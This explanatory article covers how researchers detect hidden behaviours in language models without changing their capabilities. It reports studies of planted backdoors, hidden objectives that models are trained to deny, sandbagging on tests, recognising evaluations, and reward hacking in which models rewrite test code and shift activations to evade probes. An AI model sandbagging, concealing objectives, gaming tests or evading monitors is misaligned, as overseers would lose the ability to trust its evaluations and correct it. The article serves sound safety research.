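# Detecting hidden harmful behaviour in AI models without changing what they can do

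## What a hidden behaviour is and what counts as detecting it

A hidden behaviour is something an AI model tends to do in some circumstances that ordinary testing and asking the model do not reveal. For example, a model might write insecure code only for users who mention a certain company, or do badly on a test only when a high score would lead to restrictions on the model. The problem is most pressing for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because companies now let them write software and act on users' behalf. The people who rely on a model also rarely see how its developer trained it.

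*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) treats all hidden behaviours as one problem, in which a finished model behaves well on ordinary inputs but differently under narrow conditions, and the auditor knows neither the conditions nor the behaviour. Most methods for solving this problem use numbers from inside the model.

### Weights, activations and training

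Software splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers, typically several thousand long. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to a token's list from that list and information from the tokens before it, then adds the update to the list. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The lists of numbers the model computes along the way are its activations.

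What each layer computes depends on the model's weights, also called parameters, of which large models have billions. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but the activations are new for every text. Anyone who has the weights can run a question through the model and read the activations at any layer before the model produces the first word of its answer.

A training algorithm sets a model's weights; developers don't write them by hand. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the true next token more probable. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers helpfully. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the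 algorithm makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design this process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

Training can also produce habits that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one. After the company launched GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Staff eventually traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", yet during training the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in samples without the Nerdy prompt. This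 was not a hidden behaviour, because users could see the word in their responses. Even so, finding the cause took months, and far fewer people would notice a tendency that appeared only for a rare kind of user.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Safety researchers distinguish capability from propensity. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) define a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as a behavioural tendency. Their example is a model that knows how to teach someone to make a bioweapon but refrains from doing so. Hidden behaviours are propensities. A model needs much the same skill to write a secure program as to slip a flaw into one, and the danger depends on when it does each.

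Testing what a model can do is therefore a poor substitute for testing what it tends to do. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures whether models acting as agents turn to misaligned tools under pressure, found that safety propensity was largely decoupled from general capability. Definitions of propensity vary a little. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of an AI model, reserves "unsafe propensities" for tendencies that emerge without explicit teaching, which would exclude anything an attacker planted on purpose. A wider definition that includes planted behaviour is better suited to detection, because an auditor with a finished model usually cannot tell whether a behaviour was planted or emerged by accident.

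### Four kinds of hidden behaviour

A **backdoor** is a behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported planting one in a set of models by adding documents to their training text. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary prose, then the trigger `<SUDO>`, then several hundred tokens of gibberish. The trained models wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish. Davies and Gal (2025) report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough both for a model with 600 million weights and for one with 13 billion, although the larger model was trained on over 20 times as much text. One hundred documents were too few. It is still unknown whether the same small number could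 plant a behaviour more dangerous than gibberish.

A **concealed objective** is broader, because a single aim can drive many different acts. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an example based on reward models, which imitate human judgement to score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught a version of Claude that these errors were real and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit. The only link between the 52 behaviours is the belief that reward models score them highly, so this is good evidence that the model had learned an objective rather than 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained the model never to admit its reasons,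 so if an auditor asks why a sushi recipe contains chocolate, it gives a vague answer about depth of flavour.

A **bias limited to a context** appears only in certain situations and needs no secret password to trigger it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, includes a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. The condition is a fact about the user, which can come up in any wording or not at all. A tester at another company could work with this model for weeks and see nothing odd.

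**Sandbagging** is deliberate underperformance on tests. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics, then added that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model did worse with the extra instruction than without it, and its written reasoning included the need to underperform. Sandbagging is a propensity that hides a capability, and it threatens safety policy because developers decide which safeguards a model needs partly by testing what it can do.

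### Why ordinary testing misses them

Ordinary testing means sending a model prompts and reading its replies. It can fail because nobody tries the trigger. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>15</sup> different strings of three tokens, and a tester who tried a million every second would need about 30 years to try them all. Biases tied to a context are easier to find by chance, but somebody still has to think of the context. Sheshadri and colleagues found that default prompting often failed to bring out such behaviours at all, and an auditing agent "cannot identify something it never observes".

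A model's denial that it has a hidden behaviour is weak evidence that it doesn't. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young object that asking the model assumes both that it can accurately report how it would behave in other situations and that it tends to do so. Either assumption can be false. Some of the AuditBench models confessed at first, on about half the prompts in one group, but a modest amount of further training against confession cut the rate to 2% or less and left the behaviours in place.

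A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, warn that a misaligned model that understands its situation could look safe in evaluations by sandbagging, despite having a dangerous capability. They add that AI companies might deliberately hide their models' capabilities from auditors, as Volkswagen hid its cars' high emissions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

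More testing of the same kind helps only up to a point. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt elicits it, meaning a prompt that does not supply the skill. For example, the prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French dictionary. By that definition, it is hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, because testers may not have found the prompt that would elicit it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) draws the same conclusion about behaviour, that tests cannot yet rule out a given harm.

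### Black-box and white-box methods

A black-box method uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Besides chatting with the model, an auditor can write the opening words of its answer and let it continue, or have it write the user's side of a conversation, where its training to conceal the behaviour may not apply. A white-box method uses the model's activations or weights, so the auditor needs the developer's cooperation or a model whose weights are public.

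The argument for examining a model's internals is that a conditional behaviour requires the model to compute whether the condition holds, and this computation may leave a trace in the activations even when the output looks harmless. But if nobody supplies the trigger, the model may never run the computation that would reveal the behaviour, and there may be nothing in the activations to detect. Haselhorst and colleagues report that prompts close to the trigger in meaning also produce unusual activations, which would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young are more sceptical, writing in March 2026 that practically all useful assessments are behavioural because researchers do not yet understand model internals well enough to evaluate safety from them rigorously. Settling this dispute requires measuring how well detection works in cases where the right answer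 is known.

### Model organisms

If a detector finds nothing wrong with a newly released model, nobody can tell whether the detector is right, because nobody knows what hidden behaviours the model has. Researchers therefore test detectors on models they have trained to have a known flaw. They call these "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models by fine-tuning a strong model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. Good answers with the password prove that the model had the ability all along, which gives researchers a known answer to check a detector against. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used the same method in a contest between a team that built models and a team that inspected them. A model counted as a sandbagger only if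 the password raised its accuracy by at least ten percentage points on at least one test. The builders also supplied models with odd but harmless habits, such as piling up double negatives. Without these decoys, a detector that flagged every strange model would look perfect.

Planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning may leave a behaviour easier to find than one that emerged diffusely over a long training run. But Taylor and colleagues suspect that deliberately trained sandbagging can be harder to detect than sandbagging that arises by accident, partly because the model need not reason about it in writing. A detector's score on model organisms could therefore overstate or understate how well it would perform on a model that went wrong by accident.

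### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each case a score, and a person chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. Two numbers describe the result. The true positive rate is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Take ten cases, four of them harmful, in order of score:

| Score | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
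|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | harmful | harmful | harmless | harmful | harmless | harmful | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags three of the four harmful cases and one of the six harmless ones, for a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of about 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.33 catches all four harmful cases but raises the false alarms from one to two of the six harmless ones. Raising it to 0.75 removes the false alarms but misses two of the four harmful cases.

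Researchers use the AUROC to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and it equals the chance that the detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. The example has 4 harmful and 6 harmless cases, which make 24 pairs. The harmful cases at 0.95 and 0.80 outrank all six harmless ones, the case at 0.60 outranks five and the case at 0.35 outranks four. The detector therefore ranks 21 of the 24 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and perfect ranking gives 1.

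The AUROC doesn't account for how rare harm is, which can matter more than anything else in practice. If a service has a million conversations a day and ten are harmful, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would catch nine of the ten and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The false positive rate would have to be roughly one in 110,000 for there to be as many real alarms as false ones.

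### Judging a model and judging an output

Those figures apply to detectors that flag single outputs while a model is in use. A detector's other job is to judge a whole model before release, where each case is an entire model and there are few cases to test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) identified all three models they had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. That is a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero, but an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both of these one time in four. The saboteurs also had no training in concealment. In the contest that Taylor and colleagues ran, the inspectors at first missed one of two sandbaggers and flagged all three benign models. The researchers declined to estimate general rates from so few cases.

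Studies also differ in what an auditor must deliver. Taylor and colleagues asked for at least 90% confidence on every sandbagger, no more than 50% on any benign model, and evidence that a referee could understand. Marks and colleagues ran a contest in which teams had to explain the cause of a behaviour and list the other behaviours with the same cause. In AuditBench, the auditor gets ten guesses and succeeds if any one is correct. Success rates from the three are therefore not comparable. An auditor could also do well on AuditBench while leaving a developer unsure which of ten suspected problems to fix.

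A monitor for single outputs has a narrower task, since it only has to raise an alarm at the right moment. Some can do this before the model starts to answer, such as the detectors Anthropic described in 2024, which read activations at the last token of the user's prompt. A monitor also doesn't depend on anyone finding the trigger in advance, because whoever sets off the behaviour supplies it. However, the model is already in use when the alarm sounds.

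## Why detection can raise safety and leave capability unchanged

Most ways of making a model safer change the model. Retraining adjusts its weights to make a bad behaviour less likely, and unlearning adjusts them to remove dangerous knowledge. Steering adds a list of numbers to the activations while the model runs, to push it towards or away from some behaviour. Any of these can also make the model better or worse at ordinary work. A detector doesn't have to change the weights or activations, so it can improve safety while leaving the model's capability unchanged. The capability of the product that people use stays only roughly the same, and researchers disagree about whether detection speeds up AI progress as a whole.

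### Reading without changing

Suppose a model receives a text, computes activations h and uses them to produce an output. A detector D is separate software that takes the activations and computes a score:

s = D(h)

A detector's score might estimate the probability that the model is lying. Computing the score doesn't change the model's weights, and the score isn't fed back into the model, so the output is the same whether or not the detector is running. Coding and reasoning benchmarks mark the model's outputs, so the marks don't change either. This follows from how the detector works, so no experiment is needed to confirm it.

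Training the detector doesn't change what the model can do, as long as the training adjusts only the detector's weights. If it also adjusted the model's weights to make the activations easier to read, the result would be a different model, and someone would have to rerun the benchmarks.

Detection methods vary in what they touch, but none of the main families needs to alter the model that users receive:

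| Method | What the auditor does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | Trains a small classifier to predict a property of the model's state from its activations | The classifier |
| Features and descriptions | Trains another network to break activations into recognisable parts or describe them in words | The other network |
| Comparison | Compares the weights or activations of two versions of a model | Nothing |
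| Test fine-tuning | Trains a copy of the model and sees what it learns unusually fast | The copy, often only a few added weights |
| Trigger search | Looks for an input that sets off a backdoor | The input |
| Prompting | Writes prompts and reads the replies | The input |

Even steering can be used for measurement. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (Google DeepMind interpretability team, 2025) gives an example. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers then subtracted from its activations a direction associated with awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. This steering changes the model's behaviour during the test but not its weights.

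Sandbagging complicates this slightly. If auditors catch a model sandbagging and get it to try, its measured ability rises but its real ability stays the same. If the developer then trains the model to stop underperforming, it becomes more useful. That gain comes from the training, but without the detector the developer might not have known the training was needed.

### From a score to a decision

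A detector improves safety only if its score changes what someone does. For example, a developer might delay a release, retrain the model, investigate further or block a particular answer.

Take a developer who thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a harmful hidden behaviour. The developer's audit catches 60% of harmful models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are harmful and 900 are harmless. The audit flags 60 of the harmful models and 45 of the harmless ones, so 40 harmful and 855 harmless models pass. The chance that a model is harmful given that it passed is

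(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.895 ≈ 4.5%

A pass therefore cuts the probability by a little more than half, while a flag raises it to 60 in 105, or about 57%. That is a good reason to hold a model back, but it is far from proof that something is wrong with it.

If the developer releases all 1,000 models regardless of the detector's results, 100 harmful ones reach the public, the same number as without the detector. Holding back the flagged models reduces that number to 40 but also delays 45 harmless ones.

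These results depend heavily on the starting estimate, which is usually a guess. A developer who starts at 1% instead of 10% ends at about 0.4% after a pass and only 11% after a flag. The results also depend on what other evidence the developer has. Suppose the developer starts at 10% and runs a second audit with the same error rates. If the two audits make mistakes independently, a model that passes both has about a 1.9% chance of being harmful. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the chance stays at 4.5%, as it was after one pass. Detectors that work in different ways are therefore worth having, even if none of them is very accurate.

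### What users lose to false alarms

A monitor that can block answers does not change the model's ability, but it can make the product worse. Suppose a coding assistant completes 80% of its tasks and a monitor wrongly blocks 1% of harmless tasks. If the mistaken blocks are spread evenly over the tasks, the success rate falls to 0.80 × 0.99 = 79.2%.

The loss is larger for agents that work in many steps. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm that ends the task, an agent gets through all of them without one only 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 61% of the time, so the same assistant would complete about 48% of its tasks. The loss in practice should be smaller, because false alarms on neighbouring steps tend to occur together and a developer can send a flagged step for a second check instead of stopping the work. Detectors also use computing time, although a probe needs very little.

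These drawbacks affect safety too. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to assessing catastrophic risks from AI, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue that designers are more likely to include safety features with smaller drawbacks. A company under competitive pressure has a reason to turn off a monitor that keeps interrupting its customers.

### Capabilities externalities

Research on a detector could speed up AI progress by helping people build stronger models, even if the detector leaves every existing model unchanged. Hendrycks and Mazeika use "capabilities externality" to mean a side effect of safety research that improves models' general abilities, such as accuracy and reasoning on typical problems.

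Hendrycks and Mazeika are concerned about research that raises a safety score and general ability together. A more intelligent model may avoid more accidents, but it can also do more damage, so a higher safety score doesn't show that overall risk has fallen. They ask researchers to measure a method's effect on both its safety goal and scores that track general ability. Their example is anomaly detection, which means noticing unusual inputs or behaviour. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, more accurate models were also better at anomaly detection, so a researcher could report progress on safety by training a better image classifier. But researchers could also improve detection without substantially raising accuracy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend aiming for that.

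Two years later, a larger group that included both of them checked how many safety benchmarks had this problem. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. If PC<sub>1</sub> is the list of 12 weights, then

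capability score of model i = (B · PC<sub>1</sub>)<sub>i</sub>

This one score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, one of the strongest models in the study, scored 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

The researchers then ranked the models by capability score and by their results on each safety benchmark, with higher results always meaning safer. The Spearman correlation between two rankings is 100% if they are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation with one another of 67.5%. Some of the results for safety benchmarks were:

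| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | It resists machine-generated attacks on its safeguards | −28.4% |
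| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks the researchers studied largely tracked general ability. A company could train a bigger model, score higher on these benchmarks and advertise the result as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing".

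The results are somewhat encouraging for work on hidden behaviours. The ethics benchmark that correlated strongly with capability tests what a model knows, whereas MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy test what it tends to do, and more capable models did worse on both. Hidden behaviours are also tendencies, so there is little reason to expect them to disappear as models become more capable. However, Ren and colleagues warn against relying on such distinctions without measurement. They also did not cover transparency, anomaly detection or backdoors, because those areas lacked well-established benchmarks.

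A correlation across models is also weak evidence of what happens when someone improves a method on one fixed model. In the study, the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models. Yet the same score can be a fair way to compare techniques for improving confidence estimates on a single model. Researchers avoid the same problem when they compare two detectors on one fixed model. They still can't rule out that their ideas will help someone else build a stronger model, and a benchmark correlation wouldn't show whether that will happen.

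### Does understanding models help to build stronger ones?

Many detectors draw on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, describe three ways this research could advance capability. It could directly reveal an improvement, inspire someone else to find one, or provide tools that speed up trial and error, for instance by letting engineers check whether a model has learned a particular concept.

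Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no direct improvement, but they knew of two capability papers that cited Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation. Induction heads are parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern in the text and continue it the same way. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* says the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, such as H3 and BASED, which are an alternative to the standard design of language models. It also says the discovery of "register tokens" improved image-processing models. A commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study* recalls that worry about H3 helped start the 2023 debate, but thinks the paper shouldn't change anyone's mind much.

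Interpretability research may have contributed little to capability so far only because it doesn't yet work very well. Hobbhahn and Chan think it likely that its usefulness for capability is proportional to its usefulness for alignment. Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, predicts that a field successful enough to matter will find serious capability improvements before it makes AI safe. Soares supports the research but thinks it should become private at that point, with results shared only among people who promise not to use them to build stronger models. A reader commenting on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* similarly compares interpretability to quantum mechanics, which doesn't have separate branches for reactors and bombs.

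Several people disagreed. Another commenter in that thread replied that publishing helps interpretability more than capability, because far fewer people work on it. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected, observed that methods for making models more interpretable usually make them perform worse. A reader of Soares's post argued that interpretability tools improve when thousands of people use them, which secrecy would prevent. That reader would accept capabilities being six months further ahead if everyone could look inside their models.

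The claim of proportionality is most convincing for complete explanations. Someone who understood exactly how a model plays chess could probably write a better chess program. A probe that flags an answer as probably deceptive helps an engineer much less, because it doesn't explain how the model produces that answer or any other. Hobbhahn and Chan agree that detection-focused techniques such as probing seem to carry less risk than basic discoveries about how networks work. Their worry would apply to a detector that also explained why a model fails at ordinary tasks, because engineers could use it for debugging.

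Newer evidence suggests that interpretability can sometimes help performance. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports on models with interpretability built into their training. Both capability and interpretability improved as the company increased computing power by a factor of 1,000. This suggests that interpretable models can still benefit from scale, but it doesn't show that interpretability caused the gains in capability. *Features as Rewards* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It describes training a model on internal signals, of a kind usually used for monitoring, to reduce hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). A model that makes fewer factual errors is both more useful and safer.

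### When the score goes back into training

When a model is trained on a detector's score, the detector no longer only reads the model. Its score helps determine the weights, so it can change what the model is able to do. This training can also make the detector less reliable. A model rewarded when a hallucination probe doesn't flag anything can learn either to stop hallucinating or to hallucinate in ways the probe misses.

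Developers of these techniques acknowledge the problem. Goodfire, a company that uses interpretability to control what models learn, says in its statement *Intentional design* that naive approaches eventually fail because the model finds a new way to express the concept. Two Goodfire researchers described a hallucination probe of this kind in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution. They defended the research but said such techniques were immature and probably shouldn't be used on the most advanced models yet.

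Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, published a detailed test of the problem. Reward hacking means earning reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, in three settings with loopholes:

- In the coding setting, the model earned reward for programs that passed tests, but it could rewrite the function that ran the tests.
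- In the medical setting, it earned 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess.
- In the biography setting, it could raise its score by adding many facts, including false ones.

Each experiment ran ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. Some runs used a probe as the monitor, and others used a second language model as a judge. The probe's threshold was set to give a 5% false positive rate on separate validation data.

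In the coding setting, every run without a monitor learned to cheat. Most runs still cheated when reward was subtracted each time the monitor raised an alarm. When the monitor was the probe, the model first found kinds of cheating that the probe already tended to miss. Later, the model's activations shifted so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. When the monitor was the judge, cheating programs came with more excuses. The share with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test results rose from 5% to 21%.

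A monitor's accuracy before training did not reliably predict whether it would keep working during training. The researchers simulated monitors by taking the true answers and flipping some at random. A simulated monitor with only 70% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate. Its mistakes followed no pattern, so the model couldn't learn to exploit them.

A monitor can also become much less sensitive even as it stops the bad behaviour. Wong and colleagues trained a second probe on examples of cheating from three of the earlier unmonitored runs. It suppressed cheating well. But in runs with seven new orderings of the data, its average score for the same text was 0.32 lower on the trained model's activations than on the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who saw only that the cheating had stopped might go on trusting the weakened probe.

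In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan recommended keeping another detector in reserve, warning that companies might train against published tests for deception and overfit to them. The coding experiment suggests that this gives only partial protection. In three runs in which the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by between 30% and 34%. All four judges were language models reading the same text, so a very different kind of detector might have lost less accuracy.

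How a monitor is used matters as much as the choice of monitor. Heavier penalties reduced cheating but encouraged evasion, and in the harshest version 40% of runs collapsed into producing only wrong answers. Dropping flagged answers from the training data, instead of penalising them, stopped the model's activations from shifting to evade the probe, but didn't stop the cheating that the probe had missed from the start. Many earlier studies ran the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training then can't lower the probe's score by changing its own activations, though it can still write text that misleads the probe.

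With improved designs, including more sensitive thresholds and stronger judges, the monitors worked much better in the other two settings. In the medical setting, the probe cut the rate of agreeing with patients' wrong guesses by 22.4 percentage points compared with no monitor, but lowered performance by 1.2 points. In the biography setting, the judge cut the rate of reward hacking by 86.2 points, while the probe cut it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of hallucinations in its training data but caught only about 30% of those that emerged as the model learned to hack. All these results come from one small model, and the researchers knew about the loopholes in advance, which makes the task easier than finding an unknown hidden behaviour.

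The choice of monitor also affected how well the model learned to program. The model honestly solved 19.4% of the test problems after training with the stronger of two monitors, GLM 5.1, and 12.7% after training with the other, Qwen3 235B. A better monitor can therefore produce a more capable model when it is used in training.

Developers can create the same feedback without any automatic reward. With the audit that catches 60% of harmful models, a developer might respond to each flag by making small changes and running the audit again, up to three runs in total. If the changes don't remove the harmful behaviour and the audit's errors are independent each time, a harmful model has a 1 − 0.6<sup>3</sup> ≈ 78% chance of passing. Nearly all harmless models pass too, so a pass lowers the probability that a model is harmful from 10% to only about 8%, compared with 4.5% if the audit is run only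 once. An outsider needs to know how many attempts came before a pass to interpret it.

### Whether a passed audit brings releases forward

Better detection could also speed up the release of powerful models by making developers more confident. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the objection that safety work creates a false sense of security and leads to earlier deployment. They reply that many companies in 2022 had no credible safety effort, but accept that as the field matures, it should guard against this danger.

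An audit that gives accurate information can raise or lower risk, depending on what the developer would have done without it. In the earlier example, a developer who would have released all 1,000 models releases 40 harmful ones instead of 100. A more cautious developer, who would accept a 4.5% chance that a model is harmful but not a 10% chance, would have released none without the audit. With it, that developer releases 40 harmful models, along with 855 harmless ones that the public would otherwise have gone without.

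*The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contains evidence for both patterns. Amodei wrote that a reliable "brain scan" for AI models would probably arrive within five to ten years, but that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If developers release such systems before the scan is ready, it will mostly be useful for catching problems in models they would have released anyway. But Amodei also wrote that companies avoid using AI in some high-stakes financial and safety-critical work because they can't set limits on its errors, and that Anthropic would seek a commercial advantage from interpretability. In those industries, better detection would lead companies to use AI for work it doesn't do now, and any harmful behaviour that detection missed would carry over into that work.

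## Classifiers trained on a model's activations

Probes are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They are the simplest white-box detectors and among those that need the least compute to run. Both Google and OpenAI now use them. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the standard version as a logistic regression trained on labelled activations from one layer.

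### Fitting a linear probe

The researchers first collect two kinds of text, such as honest and deceptive answers. Ideally, the texts come in pairs that differ only in the property of interest. They then run each text through the model and record the activations at one layer, often near the middle. In the simplest version, they keep only the activations at the last token.

Each text is now a list of numbers, h. Fitting the probe means finding a direction w, which is a list of the same length, along which the two kinds of text separate. Real lists have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic:

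| Text | Activation h | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive 1 | (3, 1) | 3 |
| Deceptive 2 | (4, 3) | 4 |
| Deceptive 3 | (5, 2) | 8 |
| Honest 1 | (1, 2) | −4 |
| Honest 2 | (2, 4) | −3 |
| Honest 3 | (0, 3) | −8 |

The deceptive activations have a mean of (4, 2) and the honest ones a mean of (1, 3). The difference-of-means method subtracts the second from the first, so w = (3, −1). The probe's score is

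s = w·h + b

where w·h multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. The constant b puts a score of zero halfway between the two means. The halfway point is (2.5, 2.5), where w·h = 7.5 − 2.5 = 5, so b = −5. This gives the scores in the table. A new text with activation (3, 2) scores 9 − 2 − 5 = 2, on the deceptive side.

Logistic regression uses the same formula for the score but finds w and b differently. It converts each score into a probability that the text is deceptive, p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>), so a score of 2 becomes 88%. Training adjusts w and b to make this probability high for deceptive texts and low for honest ones.

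The two methods can give different results when one of the numbers varies a lot for unrelated reasons. Suppose two deceptive texts have activations (2, 10) and (2, −6), and two honest ones have (0, 8) and (0, −8). The first number alone separates the deceptive texts from the honest ones. But the difference of means is (2, 2), so the resulting probe weights both numbers equally and misclassifies two of the four texts. Logistic regression would learn to give the second number no weight.

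If each activation has 4,000 numbers and there are 200 training texts, some direction will separate almost any labelling of those texts, including a random one. Perfect accuracy on the training texts is therefore very weak evidence that a probe works, and researchers have to test it on texts it wasn't trained on. This test can still mislead them if the new texts share a coincidental pattern with the training texts. For example, if every deceptive text in both sets is about money and every honest one is about the weather, the probe's direction w may track money rather than deception.

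The last step is to choose a threshold. For a false positive rate of 1%, a developer can score 10,000 harmless texts and set the threshold so that only the 100 highest scores exceed it. The rate will stay near 1% only while real traffic resembles those 10,000 texts.

### Long inputs and the Gemini probes

A model computes activations for every token, so a probe can produce thousands of scores for one text, and these must be combined. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that the method of combining them can determine whether a probe works at all. They trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. These probes detect harmful users rather than hidden behaviour in the model, but a probe for hidden behaviour would have the same problem with long texts.

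Averaging a probe's scores across all tokens can miss a harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose the request takes up 20 tokens that score 4 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 40 tokens the average is 1.5, which is above a threshold of zero. If the user pastes the same request into 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses it.

An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It first passes each token's activation through a small neural network to get a new list, y<sub>j</sub> for token j. One learned list of numbers, q, then determines how much each token counts, and another, v, determines the token's score:

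score = Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>j</sub> (v·y<sub>j</sub>), where a<sub>j</sub> = e<sup>q·y<sub>j</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> e<sup>q·y<sub>k</sub></sup>

The full probe has several such pairs of q and v, called heads, and adds up their results. Suppose q·y is 5 higher for the harmful tokens than for the others, so each harmful token gets e<sup>5</sup> ≈ 148 times as much weight. The harmful tokens then get 99% of the total weight in the 40-token prompt but only 0.3% among 900,000 tokens, where the probe misses the request again.

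Using the highest score of any token avoids the dilution but causes false alarms on long prompts. If each harmless token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring high enough to set off the alarm, a harmless prompt of 40 tokens sets it off 0.04% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens sets it off more than 99.9% of the time.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work is a compromise. It slides a window of 10 tokens along the text, computes an attention-weighted average inside each window, and takes the highest of those averages. The rest of the prompt can't dilute a harmful passage, and a stray token usually has neighbours to offset it. The researchers tested this design and several others on long prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens:

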